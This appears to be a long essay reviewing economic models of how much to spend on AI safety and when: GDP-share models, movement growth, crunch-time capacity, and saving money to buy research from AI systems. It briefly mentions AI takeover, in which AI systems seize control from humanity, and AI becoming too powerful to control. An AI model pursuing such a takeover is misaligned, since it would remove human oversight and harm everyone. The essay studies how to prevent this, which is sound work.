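δ₀ is the risk if they do nothing, φ the part of it that money can remove, and ξ the fraction of that part that one year's GDP would remove. His baseline is a 1% risk in ten years, with φ and ξ both at one half. People should spend until the last dollar buys a reduction in risk worth exactly the consumption they give up for it.

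In the baseline, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. Both calculations include only people alive today. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the baseline amount to 29.5%.

| Years until the risk arrives | Best share of GDP per year | Total spending, in years of GDP | Remaining risk |
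|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 0.85 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 1.58 | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 2.04 | 0.62% |

If the danger is nearer, the best yearly rate of spending is higher, but total spending is lower. The rate is only slightly higher when the danger is five years away than when it is ten, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. People in this model cannot invest money now and spend it on reducing the risk later, so the model gives funders no direct guidance on when to spend.

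Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly when the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. How often the answer is zero depends on the ranges he chose. In the baseline case, the best share would be zero if spending one year's GDP removed only a tenth of the reducible risk instead of half. In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still claims that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered.

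*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety, and calls for immediate, substantial increases. An article in the Indian newspaper DT Next put actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones thought could be justified. If the article took Jones's figure to be 1% of American GDP, actual spending would be about $90 million a year. Bergal's team alone gave away more than that in 2025, so the percentage is probably too low by now, but the gap is still enormous.

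One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, roughly seventy times the whole fund in Cook and Corlouer's model. The two models also give very different estimates of what money can achieve. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, $4 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about one in two million. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the same amount raises the chance of success from about 3% to 32%. Part of the gap arises because Cook and Corlouer consider only the cases where effort can change the outcome, and their "success" can mean more than avoiding extinction. Most of it comes from guesses about how effective safety spending is, for which neither paper has direct evidence.

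## Models of growing people and skills before using them

In Dickens's model and the one in Cook and Corlouer's main paper, a funder can add people by spending money. A real field also grows because its members persuade and train each other, and because outsiders come to trust it. In three other models, the quantity that grows is people, skill or trust, and the question is when a movement should stop building it and start using it.

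### Awareness and inclination

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, charted everyone in society by awareness, meaning how much they know about a movement, and inclination, meaning how favourably they see it or would if they knew more. People who are high on both join the movement and spread its ideas, while people who know a lot about it and dislike it become its opponents.

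He thought a growing movement could end up in one of four states. It saturates if it has enough people to do all the useful work. It collapses if opinion turns against it or its members lose interest. It wins acceptance if nearly everybody comes to agree, as happened with removing lead from consumer products. Otherwise it stays controversial, as in the abortion debate, with nearly everyone aware of it but only some people supporting it. He expected most large movements to be controversial.

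If the movement's eventual size is fixed, a new recruit can only bring its growth forward. The value of doing so is:

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time by which growth comes forward

Suppose a movement has 10,000 people, gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits put it one day ahead of schedule until it levels off. That adds 90,000 days of work, or about 250 years, so each recruit adds about 25 years. Each would add only 2.5 years if the movement levelled off at 20,000, and 2,500 years if it reached ten million. These figures depend on outreach also keeping up the supply of people who might join next. Cotton-Barratt thought that persuading ten near-members to fill in a form could be worth as little as a tenth as much.

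The formula has no deadline, so it includes work that members do long after the movement has stopped growing. If AI arrives before the movement stops growing, its size on that day replaces its eventual size in the formula. The table applies this to the movement of 10,000 people. In the middle column, growth compounds at the current rate of 36.5% a year until the movement reaches 100,000 people. In the right-hand column, the movement gains 10 people a day regardless of its size.

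| AI arrives in | Years of work per recruit if growth compounds | Years of work per recruit if growth is steady |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 years | 5.4 | 3 |
| 5 years | 14 | 5 |
| 10 years | 25 | 10 |

If growth is steady, recruits contribute only their own work, because they don't bring in anyone else. Cotton-Barratt warned that early recruits matter much less when something outside the movement drives its growth, such as the spread of a new technology. This may be partly true of AI safety, since people probably join the field after each impressive new AI system, whatever its existing members do.

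### When fast growth does harm

Cotton-Barratt compared two ways of growing a movement, publicity and advocacy. Publicity, such as a stunt that many newspapers report, raises awareness. Advocacy, such as a persuasive opinion piece, reaches fewer people but makes them more favourable to the movement. If a movement's eventual size depends on what people think of it, small changes in opinion can change that size a lot. For example, if only people at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average join, a movement in a population of a billion would have 72,000 members. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 would add another 35,000.

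In another of his examples, a movement of 10,000 people will eventually reach a million. A controversial campaign would recruit 300 people at once but put off 1% of those who might ever have joined. It would bring growth forward by a month, which is worth about 81,000 years of work. But the movement would end up 10,000 people smaller, losing 200,000 years of work over the twenty years after it levels off. The campaign looks worthwhile only if the 1% is taken from the movement's current size, which makes the loss 100 people.

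The campaign does more harm than good only if the movement stays at full size for more than about eight years. Someone who expects AI before then has less reason to fear controversy. Cotton-Barratt favoured publicity when direct work is much more valuable early than late. But he also thought a small group with no opponents might change government policy more than a larger group with vocal opponents. This matters whenever AI arrives if the direct work depends on political agreement.

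Cotton-Barratt also made a rough estimate for the effective altruism movement, which he put at 3,000 people each doing $5,000 of direct work per year. He valued a new member at about $300,000, or sixty years of one person's direct work. Most of that value comes from a small chance that the movement becomes enormous. In his pessimistic case, where it reaches only 50,000 people, the same method gives about $7,000, or less than a year and a half of work. He said he had pulled the numbers out of his head, but would be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

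Cotton-Barratt concluded in 2015 that young movements should give great weight to growth and mature ones should usually prefer direct work. He treated existential risk differently, because he thought a shortage of credible direct work was holding back interest in it. He therefore thought the best way to recruit was to do work that visibly helped, even if other work would have achieved more in the short term. AI safety had very few researchers then, and the argument is weaker now that newcomers can find plenty of research to read and join.

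In a 2017 foreword, he wrote that he had left out the cost of coordinating a larger movement. Doubling the movement may add much less than double the value, and for some problems the ideal group might be quite small. According to the EA Forum's *Value of movement growth* entry, coordination could get harder even if growth is slow and deliberate.

### Dividing people and money

Cotton-Barratt's formula leaves out money. Cook and Corlouer cite a model by Nuño Sempere and Trammell in which a movement has both money and members. At each moment, the movement decides how much to spend on direct work and how much on recruiting. It also divides its members among direct work, recruiting and earning money to donate.

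The movement's money grows through investment returns and donations and shrinks through spending. Its membership grows through recruiting and shrinks as people leave. Recruiting takes both money and recruiters, and it has diminishing returns. In the main example, doubling both produces only 1.36 times as many recruits. Without a limit like this, a movement whose members gave more than it cost to recruit them could grow explosively until it included everyone in the world. The good done each year depends on the money and people in direct work that year, and the model discounts later good at 0.5% a year.

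Under the best plan, the movement spends as much per recruiter as per direct worker, provided that money and people matter equally in both jobs. If it spent more per recruiter, it could do better by moving some money to direct workers and some people to recruiting.

In the long run, the share of members doing direct work shrinks towards zero. In the main example, investments earn 6%, wages grow by 3% and membership grows by 2.96% a year. The share doing direct work then falls by 0.02% a year, halving in about 3,500 years. If the returns to direct work diminish a little faster, the share falls by 0.8% a year and halves in 84 years. The movement starts to resemble a Ponzi scheme, with nearly everyone recruiting or raising money, although the number of direct workers keeps growing.

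In the 100-year simulation, the movement starts with $10 billion and 100,000 members, of whom 5% leave each year. At first, nearly all members earn money. Investments grow faster than wages, so a member does better to earn and invest now and do direct work later. The shares of members doing recruiting and direct work then rise, direct work much faster. In a 1,000-year simulation, the share doing direct work reaches about 40% before it starts to decline, and the share recruiting levels off at about 0.65%.

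These simulated figures deserve little weight. The model's long-run formulas imply that 22% of members should be recruiting, more than thirty times the simulated share. With the starting inputs, five recruiters with $20,000 bring in about six people a year, and a hundred such teams bring in only about 48, while 5,000 members leave in the first year. The movement should therefore shrink severely for decades, but the simulation shows only a slight dip. The longest runs are unrealistic because growth of 2.96% a year for a thousand years would multiply the membership by about seven trillion.

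For AI risk, the bigger problem is that the model does not account for when AI will arrive. It values a recruit by the donations he could make for as long as he stays. If a member gives $2,000 a year, rising with wages, his donations are worth about $25,000 today, after allowing for interest and the 5% chance each year that he leaves. If AI arrives in five years and only donations before then count, the same calculation gives about $8,200, so following the model would lead to spending far too much on recruiting.

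Raising the discount rate to allow for an arrival hazard doesn't fix this, because the formula for recruiting spending does not contain the discount rate. It compares the recruit's future donations with the return on other investments, and that comparison is the same for a more impatient movement. The model's strategy of earning money first is also a poor one for a movement with five years left.

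### Crunching capacity

Cook and Corlouer's alternate model does have an uncertain arrival date. In it, a community has a stock K of things that grow, including skills, people, trust and money. It can use up some of K to do direct work, such as adding safety features to current AI systems or asking developers and policymakers for favours. They call this crunching, and a period of heavy crunching is crunch time. If the community crunches at rate x, its capacity K and its stock of useful direct work C change at these yearly rates:

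change in K = r × K − x

change in C = c × x^0.3 − 0.5 × C

The growth rate r starts at 40% a year and falls towards 20%, with most of the fall in about the first ten years. The exponent of 0.3 and the competition factor c work as they do in the main model, except that competition can at most double the cost of direct work. This limit reflects the fact that much direct work, such as building safety features, does not compete for anyone's attention. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve in C.

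Direct work goes out of date quickly in this model. Cook and Corlouer's write-up seems to say that 37% of it is still useful after one year, but a depreciation rate of 0.5 a year leaves 61% after one year, 37% after two and 8% after five. If they did mean 37% after one year, the rate should have been 1, and early crunching would be worth even less. By contrast, research in their main model keeps 86% of its value after five years.

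If the arrival date of AI is known, these numbers determine how long crunch time should last. Capacity grows by 20% with each year of waiting, and work done later loses less of its value before AI arrives. Both effects favor crunching late, but diminishing returns favor spreading the work out. Ignoring the small effect of competition, the best crunching rate grows by (0.2 + 0.5)/0.7, or 100% a year compounded continuously. The community then does 63% of all its crunching in the last year and 86% in the last two.

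If the community doesn't know when advanced AI will arrive, it has to start direct work earlier than if it did, but Cook and Corlouer still recommend mostly building capacity. They recommend using up to about 3% of capacity a year on direct work at first if the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. Capacity grows by 20–40% a year, so it would still expand quickly in every case.

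These rates are much lower than the main model's 25–35% spending rates for a 2030 median, partly because capacity grows about twice as fast as money does in the main model, and partly because money in the main model buys research that lasts. The two "2030" forecasts also differ. The main model's forecast gives AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, while the alternate model's gives it a 75% chance of arriving by 2040, so more of the probability lies at later dates.

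### Building past the most likely date

In Cook and Corlouer's results, the heaviest crunching begins after the most likely arrival date, so a forum reader suspected the model was wrong. Cook and Corlouer correctly explain that capacity is still growing faster than the probability of arrival is falling, but they don't address how early the most likely date is.

The model's forecasts have long tails, so the median falls well after the peak. The table gives the peak and two other figures for each forecast, all calculated from that forecast's published median and 75% point, counting from 2022.

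| Median arrival | Most likely date | Chance that AI has arrived by the most likely date | Fastest yearly fall in the probability of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 2024 | 11% | about 15% |
| 2040 | about 2027 | 13% | about 6% |
| 2050 | about 2033 | 17% | about 4% |

On the date when AI is most likely to arrive, there is still a more than 80% chance that it has not arrived yet. A community that used up its capacity then would usually have little left when it was needed. Readers who find this surprising are probably picturing a forecast in which the most likely date is also the median.

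The last column supports the reader, though. Suppose direct work helped only at the moment people did it, and each unit added equally to the chance of success. The community should then postpone its heaviest crunching as long as capacity, after the 2% discount, grows faster than the probability of arrival falls. Growth never drops below 20%, so the probability would have to fall at a rate of at least 18% before the community should stop postponing. It never falls that fast in any of the three forecasts, so the best plan would be to keep postponing the peak, which is the build-for-ever problem again.

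In the full model, the S-shaped curve probably prevents this. Once the community can make success nearly certain, extra capacity has little use, so the community has no reason to keep waiting. But the timing of the heaviest crunching then depends on guesses about where the curve flattens, as well as on the forecast. In the medium case, for example, Cook and Corlouer assumed that crunching half of the community's capacity for a year would give a 25% chance of success if AI arrived then, a number for which nobody has good evidence.

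The finding therefore casts more doubt on the growth rate than on the model's structure, because a movement that recruits from a limited pool cannot keep growing by 20% a year for decades. If growth slowed to a few per cent a year, as it does for Cotton-Barratt's movements when they approach full size, the case for waiting past the most likely date would be much weaker.

Cook and Corlouer also warned that the early crunching rates depend heavily on the chance that AI arrives within the next few years. Their forecasts start at a probability of zero and then rise. Giving some weight to AI arriving right away would require more crunching immediately, although the later schedule would probably be similar.

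Cook's later comparison of early and late forecasts found that accurate forecasts are generally more valuable in this model than in the main one. When safety was of medium difficulty, a community that corrected a completely wrong forecast gained up to 45%, compared with up to 35% in the main model. Cook thought that checking forecasts would most help people already confident that AI was near, especially if their crunching was reducing growth. Crunching too soon uses up people and trust that would otherwise have kept growing.

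### When to switch from building to using

If everyone knew when AI would arrive, Cotton-Barratt's model and Cook and Corlouer's would lead to similar advice. Suppose a member of the movement of 10,000 needs six months to recruit one person, who can start useful work immediately. With compounding growth, recruiting beats direct work until about a year before AI arrives, or about two years before if each recruit also needs a year of training. Cook and Corlouer's community would do most of its crunching in the same period.

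When the date is unknown, the models disagree:

| Model | What grows | When to switch to direct work |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt | Number of members | As the movement approaches its full size |
| Sempere and Trammell | Members and money | Gradually, after a long period of earning money |
| Cook and Corlouer's alternate model | Skills, people, trust and money | Slowly at first, with the heaviest effort after the most likely arrival date |

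Cotton-Barratt's rule is the easiest to apply, because a movement's members can see whether its growth is slowing. But it doesn't account for AI arriving while growth is still fast, so it suits people who expect AI in several decades. Cook and Corlouer's model fits the problem better because it includes every possible arrival date. Although the growth rate it uses could be measured, its results also depend on a success curve that nobody can measure.

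None of the three models counts direct work as a way to build skill. Cook and Corlouer assume that a community can build skill for years and then use it for good safety work whenever it chooses, but researchers learn largely by doing research. They acknowledge that the alternate model requires dividing activities into those that build capacity and those that use it up. They think the main model, which covers only money, gives clearer advice. If some direct work also builds skill, a community should do more of it early than the 3% or 5–10% figures suggest.

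Another reason to start some work early is that influence over AI developers may become more expensive. Cook and Corlouer thought that governments and companies might begin competing for it as excitement about AI grew. They wrote in 2022 that if influence matters and is becoming more expensive, crunch time may already have passed.

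## Saving resources for research done by AI systems

In the models described so far, people do the research. Wei Dai made the same assumption when he argued that late money would be hard to turn into qualified researchers. If AI systems can do the research, funders can rent as many copies of a system as they can afford, without having to find, persuade or train anyone. People in the field call this work AI labour, and funders pay for it as computing time.

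### The argument for holding money back

Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy in 2024 and now works at METR, discussed the saving plan in an 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in October 2025. Wiblin suggested that Open Philanthropy's best move might be to hold billions of dollars in reserve and then spend them extremely fast on computing, so that AI systems could work on the dangers of advanced AI. Cotra agreed that this could turn out to be right. More than 80% of the foundation's grant money was paying human salaries, but she thought AI systems might be better than most of its grantees within a few years, and that most of the money should then pay for computing.

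They called the time for this spending "crunch time". Cotra meant the period that begins when AI systems are doing much of the work of improving AI, which she expected in the early 2030s. She thought it might last only about twelve months before AI became too powerful to control. (Cook and Corlouer use the same phrase for a period when a community uses up its capacity, whoever does the research.)

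AI labour can grow much faster than a human workforce, because a funder could buy ten times as much computing in an afternoon if someone were willing to sell it. The price of a given research task falls as each generation of chips does more computing per dollar and developers find ways to get the same answer from less computing. Newer systems can also do work that earlier systems could not do, however much a funder spent.

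Cotra gave another reason to concentrate spending on crunch time. The AI systems of that period are by definition good at AI research, so funders could pay for them to improve in their weak areas, for instance by developing versions that are good at moral philosophy or at defending against engineered diseases.

Researchers can save problems for later, as well as money. If a project is mostly engineering, it may be better to work on something else until AI engineers are cheap. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests that in fields where AI will help most, researchers might spend a meaningful part of their time writing research proposals for AI systems instead of carrying them out. However, engineering projects often produce the results that outsiders find easiest to judge, so a researcher who postpones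 them all may have little to show for herself.

Cotra said that even before crunch time, funders should watch for any kind of useful research that AI systems became good at and be ready to spend heavily on it. If mathematics came first, for example, a foundation could move its grants towards more mathematical kinds of safety research.

### The value of a year's wait

The following example uses invented numbers. A funder has $10 million and thinks AI has an even chance of arriving within two years, which implies a 29% chance that it arrives within one. A research task costs $1,000 in computing today and will cost $200 a year from now. He can buy 10,000 tasks today. If he waits a year, he can buy 50,000, but only in the 71% of cases where AI has not arrived first, so he can expect to buy about 35,000, or 3.5 times as many as today.

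The gain in results is much smaller if returns diminish. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 for research, five times as much work produces 1.62 times the results. After allowing for the chance that AI arrives first, the funder gains only about 15% by waiting.

The table gives the value of waiting a year with all the money, relative to spending it all today.

| Price of a task after a year | Two-year median, constant returns | Two-year median, diminishing returns | Five-year median, constant returns | Five-year median, diminishing returns |
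|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.41 | 0.87 | 1.74 | 1.07 |
| One fifth | 3.54 | 1.15 | 4.35 | 1.41 |
| One tenth | 7.07 | 1.41 | 8.71 | 1.74 |

With constant returns, waiting is better in every row of the table. With diminishing returns and a two-year median, waiting is better only if the price falls to less than a third of today's.

The funder can also spend part of the money now and save the rest. In Cook and Corlouer's research equation, returns diminish separately in each year. On that assumption, if the price falls to a fifth of its current level and the median is two years, he should spend about 45% of the money now and the rest in a year. This does 74% more good than spending it all now and 52% more than saving it all.

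Returns might instead diminish with the total amount of work, regardless of when people do it. The case for saving is then stronger, but he should still spend about a sixth of the money now in case AI arrives within the year. Saving everything is best only if each task is as useful as the last. That might hold for a long list of separate tests that people could run all at once, but it is unlikely to hold for research in general.

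### Whether AI labour will be for sale

The example assumes that the funder can buy AI labour when he wants it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra described two ways this could fail. A company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best systems for itself and sell only versions good enough to beat the competition. Or it might sell its best systems at a price no foundation could afford, because it could not use the computing time it sold to build more powerful AI.

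She expected access to be fairly open at the start of crunch time, with the leading companies perhaps a month apart and under pressure from investors to make money. She was much less sure about what would follow. If two companies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same, but if growth speeds up as a company's AI improves, the leader pulls further ahead and has less reason to sell access.

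When the gain from waiting is small, even a small chance of losing access can cancel it. If the funder in the example gains 15% by waiting, a 13% chance that nobody will sell to him cancels the gain. With constant returns, he could tolerate a 72% chance.

Cotra suggested that a funder could protect himself against a rise in the price of AI labour by holding shares in companies that profit when computing becomes expensive, such as the chip-maker Nvidia. Suppose the price of AI labour triples just as he starts to buy, and the shares triple too. A fund without these shares could buy only a third of the work it had planned for. A fund with half its money in them could buy two thirds. He could also buy chips, rent them out in ordinary times and take them back at crunch time. But chips are of little use without a good AI system to run on them, so he would also need an agreement with one of the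 developers. Neither the shares nor the chips help if every developer refuses to sell.

Money saved for crunch time is also useless if that period is too short. Cotra thought the plan needed at least six months to a year in which AI systems could do valuable safety research but were not yet too dangerous. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, nobody would have time to spend the money, or perhaps even to notice the change. AI systems may also become extremely good at improving AI while remaining poor at everything else, so that progress accelerates without giving funders anything useful to buy.

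### The case for spending heavily now

*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, also by a member of Apollo Research, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that AI may well arrive soon and that funders have been far too cautious for the past five years. It calls for spending across the whole field to reach $1–50 billion a year within two or three years. Higher salaries and faster hiring could not absorb so much money, so most of it would have to buy AI labour.

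The post proposes that funders announce grants that grow in stages:

| Stage | Running the research, mostly computing | Salaries, overheads and growth | What the team must show to get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | Some reasonable measure of safety rises as the team spends more |
| Second, $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | The measure keeps rising at larger scales, with little loss of efficiency |
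| Third, $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | No limit yet, so the team might try $1 billion |

The share of each grant for running the research rises from 60% in the first to 93% in the third, nearly the reverse of Open Philanthropy's pattern in 2025. The third grant could follow the second within months.

The staged design limits a funder's risk to $5 million before he sees evidence. It would also measure how results grow with spending, which the earlier example depends on. If returns follow Cook and Corlouer's assumption, raising the research budget from $10 million to $100 million only doubles the results, and a team could not honestly claim that it would lose little efficiency at the larger budget. A few such grants would therefore be useful even to a funder who wants to save, because they would show him how much extra money could achieve later.

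The post recommends a public programme because teams will not propose a $100 million project to funders who have never shown interest in one. The people best able to run such a project could start a company instead, and the author thinks only a serious commitment would attract them.

The weak point is the measure of safety, which a team might raise without making anything safer, particularly once $100 million depends on it. The author accepts this, but says that if every measure fails in this way, funders will at least have learned that they should stop. One reader objected that a grant of $100 million is a significant fraction of all the money available for reducing AI risk, so it ought to solve a significant fraction of the problem. The third grant alone would be roughly 70% of what Bergal's team gave away in 2025. Another reader replied that funders were not short of money and could make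 such grants on top of their existing ones. A third reader worried that each team would work alone on its own measure, when small organisations would make more progress by collaborating openly with universities and companies.

Cotra's position differs from the post's more on timing than on method. Cotra also wants AI labour to take a growing share of a foundation's spending, but she had in mind a crunch time several years away, while the post's plan is for the next two or three years. In the table of waiting values, that difference alone changes the gain for waiting a year from 15% to 41% when the price falls to a fifth and returns diminish.

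### Learning to use AI labour

The other argument for spending now is that using AI labour well is a skill that a funder cannot buy at the last minute. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes several practical limits that could prevent AI systems from doing good safety research even if they were capable of it. The field is young, so there are few examples of excellent work to train AI systems on and few experts who can judge the results. AI systems also tend to do much better at a task when people have built suitable software around them and fixed the problems one by one. And a company might not provide enough time, staff, money or computing. Carlsmith has no clever solution and says that people will need to put in the work.

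A foundation with $10 billion would still face most of these limits. It could not buy several years' worth of expert feedback in a month, because the feedback would have to come from the same few people, who are all busy with other things.

The same applies to foundations themselves. Cotra said that at Open Philanthropy in 2025, a junior employee would bring a grant proposal to a manager, who would take it to somebody more senior, through as many as four layers. Nobody would want to commit a billion dollars to one kind of research this way, and the foundation had no other process ready. If AI systems had already taken over much of the foundation's work by then, she thought the decision would be easy, since its AI team might have the equivalent of 1,000 people instead of 45 and everyone would have seen what the systems could do. The decision would be harder if AI systems were excellent at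 mathematics or some kinds of safety research but poor at judging grants, because the foundation would have to spend enormous sums on something its own staff had little experience of.

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes two uses of AI. In the simpler one, people design a procedure and AI systems carry it out, for example by writing thousands of test questions or labelling the parts of a neural network that researchers have found. The author thought much of this was already possible. In the more ambitious one, AI systems also choose the questions and come up with new ideas, and the author was much more sceptical that the systems available at the time could do this. The author expects AI systems as good as the best human researchers to make almost all the preparation for automating safety work obsolete, but still thinks it worthwhile because a head start of a few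 months would let people use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

In the small model's terms, this preparation depreciates extremely fast, so it is worth doing only if somebody uses it soon afterward. That is a good reason to prepare continually, with whatever systems are available, rather than do all the preparation years ahead.

### Which research AI systems can do first

Cotra said in 2025 that AI was greatly speeding up her friends' machine-learning research, including safety research, but helping her much less with making grants and writing emails. She expected AI systems to do worse the further a task was from machine learning and software engineering. Developers can train a system quickly on tasks where success is easy to recognise, such as writing a program that runs. They can also train it to write plans that people like reading, but running a year-long project with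 thousands of staff gives it far fewer signals to learn from.

Not all the evidence from that year pointed to speed-ups. In a randomised trial by METR, software developers working on real tasks were slower with AI tools than without them. Cotra found the result interesting but did not expect it to last. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* reports, from its author's experience, that AI systems were surprisingly bad at conceptual research given how good they were at programming. They seemed to settle for any adequate answer instead of looking for a good one. Training them to do better is difficult because the person or program marking the answers has to understand the subject.

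AI systems have improved a great deal since Cotra's interview and METR's trial. Both are a better guide to the order in which different kinds of research will become cheap than to what AI can do now. If that order holds, a funder's savings will buy machine-learning experiments first, and work on policy design, negotiation or philosophy much later, possibly after it is needed. Funders therefore have good reason to save the money they would have spent on machine-learning experiments and to keep paying people to do the other work. Cotra similarly advised people to specialise now in the work that AI systems would find hardest at crunch time.

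### Long research projects when AI is near

Long research projects may be worth starting even if people could not finish them before AI arrives, because AI systems could complete the work. Suppose a project needs fourteen years of work at human speed and AI will arrive in five years. If people work on it for four years and AI systems work ten times as fast as people in the fifth, the AI systems would do the remaining ten years' worth of work in that year, and the project would be finished on time.

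This example supports starting early less than it seems to. If AI systems worked fourteen times as fast as people, they could do the entire project in the last year. If they worked five times as fast, they could not finish it even after four years of early work. Starting early is decisive only if they work between ten and fourteen times as fast, and nobody knows how fast they will be. The main value of the early work may therefore be to show that the project is worth finishing.

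The usual reply is that AI systems will only finish a project if somebody wants them to. The companies that build the most capable systems will decide what most of them work on, and Cotra doubted that they would choose much safety research. She thought that if the companies' own safety plans failed, it would most likely be because they never moved enough AI labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might assign only 100 of them to it. If a line of research has no supporters inside the companies, years of early work on it could be wasted. Its advocates should therefore spend some of their time earning credibility, by producing results that outsiders can check and by explaining how the research would help in a way that many people accept.

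Outside researchers may not need the companies' approval. Several companies have very large amounts of computing, and if even one keeps selling access to its best system, anybody with money can continue the work. But companies may use most of their computing for their own research once that research speeds up their progress, and they may stop selling a system that criminals could use for cyberattacks. When progress is very fast, an outsider who waits three months for access may be working with a much weaker system than the companies are.

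Credibility inside AI companies and money outside them can partly substitute for each other, which gives a foundation a better reason to save than the falling price of AI labour does. Companies will pay for the safety research they think they need. But, as Cotra pointed out, people don't spend much on moral philosophy or defence against biological attacks even now, and cheap AI labour gives them no reason to want more of either. An independent fund could pay for research that nobody else would.

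### Adding and multiplying

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* criticizes the claim, sometimes made, that most safety work will happen at crunch time and that present work is therefore marginal. It suggests that people who say this may be short of ideas, but accepts that their reasoning has some logic. Whether the claim is true depends on how human and AI research combine.

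If human and AI research add together, present work counts for very little. Suppose people have done 100 units of research and AI systems will do 10,000. Ten more units of human research raise the total by 0.1%. If AI instead multiplies what people have learned, ten more units raise the total by 10%, however powerful the AI systems are. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption of logarithmic returns, the extra human work is worth about a hundred times as much in the second case as in the first.

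Ord used the additive view to estimate how much a hundredfold increase in research by AI systems would devalue present work. On the multiplicative view, the increase would not devalue present work at all. Which view is right probably depends on the kind of work. Experiments that an AI system could repeat in an hour add to the total, while choosing the right problem or finding a good way to check answers makes all later work more productive.

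### What cannot wait

Some of the work that multiplies later research can only happen in advance. An instruction like "make AI safe" is too vague for an AI system to act on, and people who had never thought about what a good plan looks like would struggle to judge the answer. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* describes a scenario in which AI systems produce thousands of proposals and researchers have very little time to read each one. Researchers would then need measures of quality that are hard to cheat and a stock of projects precise enough to hand over to AI systems. Working these out takes human judgement. It is also a form of Ord's course setting, because writing down how to recognise a good answer requires deciding which question matters.

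Projects that split into many independent parts are the best ones to save for AI systems. A hard theoretical problem, by contrast, may need several insights, each building on the one before. Cotra said in the 80,000 Hours interview that a hundred AI systems working in parallel might find the first insight quickly but would still have to go through the remaining steps in order. This is the serial depth Ord describes, and people can shorten the sequence by taking some of the steps early.

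Other preparations are slow because they involve physical things or large numbers of people. Stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment take years to build, and AI systems may not be much help with that when they first make the stockpiles necessary. Cotra also thought that a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development would need years to become a familiar idea before politicians would consider it. An AI system might work out terms that suit both countries, but people from both would still have to meet and agree to them. Governments also need time to adopt AI, and Cotra worried that regulators who lag behind would be using "horses and buggies" to keep up with companies that have fast cars.

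A funder who saves also needs a way to tell when to start spending. In 2024 Cotra's programme gave about $25 million to people building harder and more realistic tests of AI systems that act on their own, and $2–3 million for other evidence of AI's effects, such as surveys and randomised trials. Cook regards the fire alarm in his model with Corlouer as a crude version of the case where automated science predictably comes before AGI. He has not recomputed the model's results since Trammell found the error in its units.

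Even after a clear signal, a foundation might hesitate for a long time, because the signs could be misleading and it could spend $10 billion with nothing to show for it. Cotra's interviewer raised this possibility, and Cotra thought it was quite likely. She suggested that a foundation should count its spending on AI labour separately and check each year whether the share was rising as fast as AI systems were improving. If crunch time was six years away, computing should be on course to take a large share of the budget by then, so that the last increase would continue a rise that had started years before.

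## Whether to plan for early or late arrival dates

A foundation that wants to raise its spending on AI labour gradually until crunch time has to guess whether crunch time is one year away or nine. Researchers and recruiters face the same uncertainty when they decide which dates to prepare for.

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if transformative AI arrives at a particular date. The expected value of preparing for that date is its probability times its leverage, so it can be right to prepare for an unlikely date if its leverage is high enough, as Cotton-Barratt argues about the soonest dates. Oscar Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to probability than to leverage.

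### What preventing a takeover is worth

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 comparison of soon and later problems counted only the chance of solving them. In January 2026, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor of the research organisation Forethought added the value of what a solution would save. Their main example of a disaster was AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. For work that makes a takeover less likely:

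takeover impact = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

Other work improves that future, for instance by making it harder for a small group to seize power with the help of AI. For this kind:

trajectory impact = improvement in the future × chance of avoiding a takeover

One analysis compares three scenarios, in which AI systems can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies probably reaches this point first, progress then speeds up abruptly, and governments are hardly better prepared than they are now. By 2035, society has had about ten years to get used to AI as capable as today's, but the leader might be a different company, a government project or China. By 2045, America and China are about equally likely to lead, and the safety field has had twenty more years to learn and save money.

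Each author then estimated the value of the future by multiplying four probabilities. Every row of the table is conditional on no AI takeover having happened and on people having avoided the failures in the rows above.

| Chance that | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
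| No other catastrophe, such as a great war, does lasting damage | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They avoid fixing their mistakes in place or bargaining badly | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

By Taylor's figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and 1.93 times as much as in the 2045 one. By MacAskill's figures, the ratios are 1.54 and 1.58. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which would lower her 1.93 to about 1.75. MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor about all three dates, mainly because he expects few people with good enough values to hold power, but this largely cancels out of the ratios.

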